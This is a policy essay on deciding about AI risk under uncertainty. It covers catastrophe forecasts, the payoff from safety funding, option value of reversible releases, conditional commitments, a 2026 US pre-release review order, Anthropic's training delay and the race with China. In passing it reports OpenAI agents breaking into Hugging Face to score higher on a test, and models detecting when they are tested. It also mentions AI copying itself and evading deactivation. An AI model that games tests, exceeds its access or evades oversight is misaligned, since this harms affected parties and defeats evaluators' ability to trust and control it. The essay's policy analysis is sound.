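Even a small push can cancel out the benefit. Take the LEAP panel's median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100, which were 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress, and suppose that rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance. The overall risk is 3.6%. Now suppose that a research program removes a tenth of the risk in both cases, but also raises the chance of rapid progress to 25%:

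$$0.9\times(0.75\times 2\%+0.25\times 10\%)=3.6\%$$

The program has achieved nothing if the speed of progress causes the whole difference between 2% and 10%. The forecasts don't establish that it does, but the possibility shows why funders should care about side effects.

Gan concludes that a laboratory loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing power to safety before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

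Nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for limiting the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They acknowledge that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and think it is better to count harmless work as capability research by mistake than to miss real capability research. Funders could follow the same rule. If a project would make AI much more useful to customers, companies have good reason to pay for it themselves, and public money would do more good elsewhere.

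### Would anyone act on the results?

Information about the risk is useful only if someone acts on it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. Jones compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be more careful than they are, so it races too. A study that put the risk at 10% instead of 5% might not change that reasoning.

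This is a serious objection to research that only measures the risk. The study that was worth 2.85 to the minister is worth 0.57 if there is a one-in-five chance that she will act on it. Funders can improve those odds by supporting studies that officials have asked for, or whose results would feed into an existing rule.

The objection is much weaker against research that makes safeguards easier to adopt. A company in a race may reject a safeguard that makes its product 30% slower but accept one that makes it 1% slower, even if its estimate of the risk stays the same. Funding for the research doesn't have to depend on the companies' goodwill either. Jones suggests that governments could tax the chips used for AI and give the money to safety researchers.

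### What to fund if nobody knows the risk

If we count only the roughly 340 million Americans and value each life at $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The $1.8 billion that the eleven funders expect to give in 2026 would then pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in two million. The skeptics put that probability at 0.12%, so the funding would have to remove about one part in 2,300 of the risk. Removing one part in 400,000 would be more than enough at the safety leaders' estimate of 25%.

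Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, spending $1.8 billion on safety research would remove only about one part in 50,000 of the risk. That would be worthwhile given the safety leaders' risk estimates, but not given the skeptics'. To be worthwhile at every estimate in the range, the research has to be unusually effective or useful for something besides preventing extinction.

Research on monitoring and controlling AI agents is useful whether or not the risk of extinction is high. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on such methods. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate how AI agents at OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face over several days. Preventing another such break-in is worthwhile even to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is practically zero, and someone who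 puts it at 25% will want the same tools for stronger systems.

Measuring what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving is also useful at any level of risk, because economists and employers need the results even if no catastrophe is coming. The work costs little compared with Jones's figures. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with a grant of $68 million over three years. Such measurements won't establish whether a capable system would turn against people, but officials can use them to estimate how much time they have to find out.

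Training researchers is nearly as safe an investment, provided they learn skills they can use elsewhere. If the danger turns out to be small, a specialist in testing AI systems can test medical software instead.

Theoretical work on superintelligence may produce nothing of value if superintelligence is far away or turns out to be easy to control. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% has little reason to pay for it, but at 5% it can be an excellent bet, especially while the sums are as small as the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. A government that can't decide between those estimates could reasonably fund several such projects modestly and expand only those that begin to produce methods that work on real systems.

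## What else can be decided while the evidence is incomplete?

Research takes years, and in the meantime governments have to decide whether to allow, restrict or encourage AI systems whose risks nobody can measure well. Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A government can repeal a reporting rule, but if it lets a company publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them.

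### The value of being able to change course

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a natural area. People who leave an old forest standing can still cut it down next year, but they can't undo cutting it down. If they will know more next year about what the forest is worth, leaving it alone has an additional value, because they can use that information when they decide. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

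Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model. Publication would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case criminals will learn to misuse it by the second year and do damage of 70. Researchers will find out during the first year whether it is dangerous. The company could instead offer the model only through its own website for the first year. That would bring benefits of 8, and the company could still withdraw the model.

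| Choice | Model is safe (80%) | Model is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then publish if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Offer it online for a year, then publish if safe | 18 | 8 | 16 |

An official who compares only "publish now" with "never publish" will allow publication, although waiting is better. If nobody learned anything during the year, publishing in the second year would lose 4 on average, so the official would refuse and waiting would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.

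But irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. The option to wait changes the official's decision only if the chance of danger is between about 17% and 29%. Below that range, publishing now would be better than waiting, because the lost year of benefits would matter more. Above it, publishing now would be worse than never publishing, so she would refuse even if she ignored what she might learn by waiting.

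Delay can also do permanent harm, since if AI speeds up medicine, some people will die because of any delay. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues for slowing down in the same essay, so he isn't using the story to dismiss caution.

### What if people learn only by using AI?

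Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries may be unable to give it up once they depend on it. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. Policies that treat every industry alike, such as a single tax on using the technology, help but generally aren't enough.

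In that model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for waiting depends heavily on this assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, waiting teaches them nothing, and adopting it sooner generally lets them find and fix problems sooner. The case for early adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

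The example with the model weights gives the same result. If researchers could learn about the danger only from users, waiting would be worth 0 and publishing at once would be worth 6. But the online release would still be worth 16, so Gans's argument supports a release the company can undo rather than an irrevocable one.

The argument also assumes that people will be alive to learn from the damage. If the damage of 70 could happen in the first year, the online release would be worth only 2. Gans is probably right that people learn more from limited use than from waiting when the risk is biased hiring software or bad medical advice, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Even for severe risks, people may learn something useful from smaller failures, some of which happen before release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how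 OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training.

### Is "more evidence first" a stalling tactic?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies control much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Familiar harms that are easy to count are also easier to document than harms that are new or spread across society. A government that acts only on well-documented harms will therefore overlook others that may be just as serious.

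They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research partly to delay regulation. This shows that an industry can call for evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is doing so. Researchers had much stronger evidence about smoking in 1965 than they have about extinction from AI today. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 ways to do so, including independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

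Others worry that rules based on weak evidence will preserve mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. That made sense when developers mostly improved models by training larger ones. They have since made a lot of progress by letting models reason for longer when people use them, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. The European Commission can change the threshold, but a rule is harder to fix once companies have built a business around complying with it or it has driven small competitors out of the market.

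People who want to regulate now and people who want to wait both worry about decisions that are hard to undo. A rule that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it partly addresses the worry about regulating too early. Requiring companies to disclose what they know partly addresses the worry about waiting too long. The dispute over a ban is much harder to resolve, because a ban may prevent people from gathering the evidence that would show whether it was necessary.

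### What the main proposals require

| Policy | Evidence needed before adopting it | Result if the risk turns out to be tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, incident reporting and disclosure | A reasonable suspicion of serious harm | Some wasted staff time |
| Commitments triggered by a capability | A reliable test for the capability | Little cost if no system reaches the trigger |
| Resilience measures | Evidence of the weakness they fix | Still useful against ordinary crime and accidents |
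| Slowing development | Good reason to think the risk is high and that extra time would reduce it | Benefits arrive later, and rivals may catch up |

Rules that produce evidence are the easiest to justify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. He also wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the models, and independent evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the access an employee has. That would reduce companies' control over the evidence. But a company can comply with all these rules and still release a dangerous model, unless somebody has the authority to act on what the evaluators find.

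In a conditional commitment, a company or government states what it will do if AI reaches a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky, who has done much to promote these, calls them "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon, its developer must not release it without safeguards that reliably prevent this. People who disagree about whether AI will reach that ability can accept the same commitment, because a skeptic expects never to have to act on it.

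A conditional commitment works only if the people making it also agree beforehand on what the ability would imply about the risk. Otherwise they only postpone the argument. Even if testers found that AI can copy itself and evade deactivation, Blake, the skeptic in the adversarial collaboration, would put the risk of a catastrophe at only 0.22%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, he wouldn't want to pay 10 for a safeguard. Yael, whose estimate would rise to 30.5%, would want to pay if the safeguard removed at least a third of the risk.

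The commitments can also be weak. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a company may miss the ability that should trigger the safeguard. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, as revised in 2025, also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a race, but the commitment may then fail when it is most needed.

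Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing damage and recovering from it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend measures such as helping software developers use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. They are skeptical of restricting who may have powerful AI, partly because restrictions concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies' defenses.

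Forecasts of cybercrime are a good reason to start with computer security. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Better defenses are worth having in both cases. But people who expect AI to become far more capable than the defenders will not think patched software is enough, so they will want other policies too.

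Slowing development needs the strongest evidence, because it delays the benefits for everyone. The nonprofit AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause but would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

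Building the ability to slow AI down is easier to justify than slowing it now, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for that ability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may not want a slowdown today, but may still want to fund the means for one in case the evidence gets worse.

### Washington's secret review

The American government has tried a mild form of oversight. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't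 authorize mandatory licensing.

In principle, this fits the advice to start with reversible rules that produce evidence. Thirty days is a short delay, and the review could find a dangerous ability before criminals do. The order also contains resilience measures, such as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses and help with security for rural hospitals and local utilities.

But the review has large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models in government systems could also attract attackers. A test of hacking abilities gives little evidence of whether a model would try to escape human control, which many of the experts with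 high estimates fear. A review before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during a company's own testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Then, on June 12, the government acted without the review, using export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had already released. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the overall arrangement a de facto licensing system. The models were back by July 1, so the decision was reversible, but companies could hardly have predicted it. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, sees the suspension as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable system.

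Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to learning from the arrangement. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

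Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But that is no reason to withhold which kinds of models the review covers or how companies can challenge a decision. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. A voluntary scheme has therefore produced the kind of entrenchment that opponents of early regulation fear.

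Critics disagree about the remedy. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order has the right structure but should have been mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects to how much it leaves to the president's discretion, outside ordinary rulemaking. A law could address both objections by requiring the tests and giving companies a way to appeal. In the meantime, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed another set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29.

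### Six weeks that bought two or three days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights; no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the company's models to other work, such as alignment.

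Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, so much of the progress continues without the training run.

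Waiting periods would do more. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay it by about two months. In a separate run of the project's model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has written could greatly reduce the risk.

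All these figures come from one organization's model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland describes his estimates for the longer waiting periods as highly uncertain. But even if the effect of the training delay were five times the estimate, it would still be about two weeks.

The delay may have benefits beyond the extra time. Like the published model in the example, stolen weights can't be taken back, so it makes sense to improve security before creating weights that are more dangerous to lose. The 100 employees may also produce safety methods that remain useful long after the delay, but nobody can judge this unless Anthropic shows what they achieved.

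Outsiders also have to trust that the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have spent the weeks refining the result anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already argued in September that companies shouldn't set the pace, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares. That argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company can reverse a voluntary delay whenever it becomes too expensive.

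### What about China?

Amodei says he rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Losing that lead might be as hard to undo as releasing a dangerous system.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put illustrative numbers on a similar argument. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and 60% when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But the company could slow down without stopping. Suppose that slowing raises its own chance of success from 80% to 90%, but adds a probability *q* that a less careful rival takes the lead. Slowing is then worthwhile when

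$$0.9(1-q)+0.6q>0.8,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Whether competition with China is a good reason to oppose a safety measure depends on how much safety the delay adds and how likely it is to lose the United States its lead. A measure that delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days uses up hardly any of a six-month lead. Incident reporting and outside testing may use up even less, so competition with China is a poor reason to oppose them, though a much better reason to oppose a five-year pause by the United States alone.

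In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports, for instance, while negotiating with China on safety. Lifland thinks that is not enough, because making superintelligence safe may take many years, longer than any lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a mutual slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

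That plan is easier to reverse than the word "pause" suggests, but it relies on the United States noticing in time that negotiations have failed. It also relies on each side being able to check what the other is doing, which is another reason to develop monitoring methods before anyone needs them.

### What forecasters expect governments to do

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would, for safety reasons, restrict an AI system's first release to the public. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

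The June order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed. It didn't count because the models were already public, but it showed that the American government was willing to restrict a model at short notice. Forecasters who expected an early restriction had pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model and to enforcement powers the EU gained in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI instead of whether companies may release it.

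The same experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these answers imply a roughly 16% chance of a disaster by 2031, far below the 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030. The panel therefore seems to think governments may well block a release before AI has caused a major disaster, and so before they have the kind of evidence that would satisfy most skeptics.
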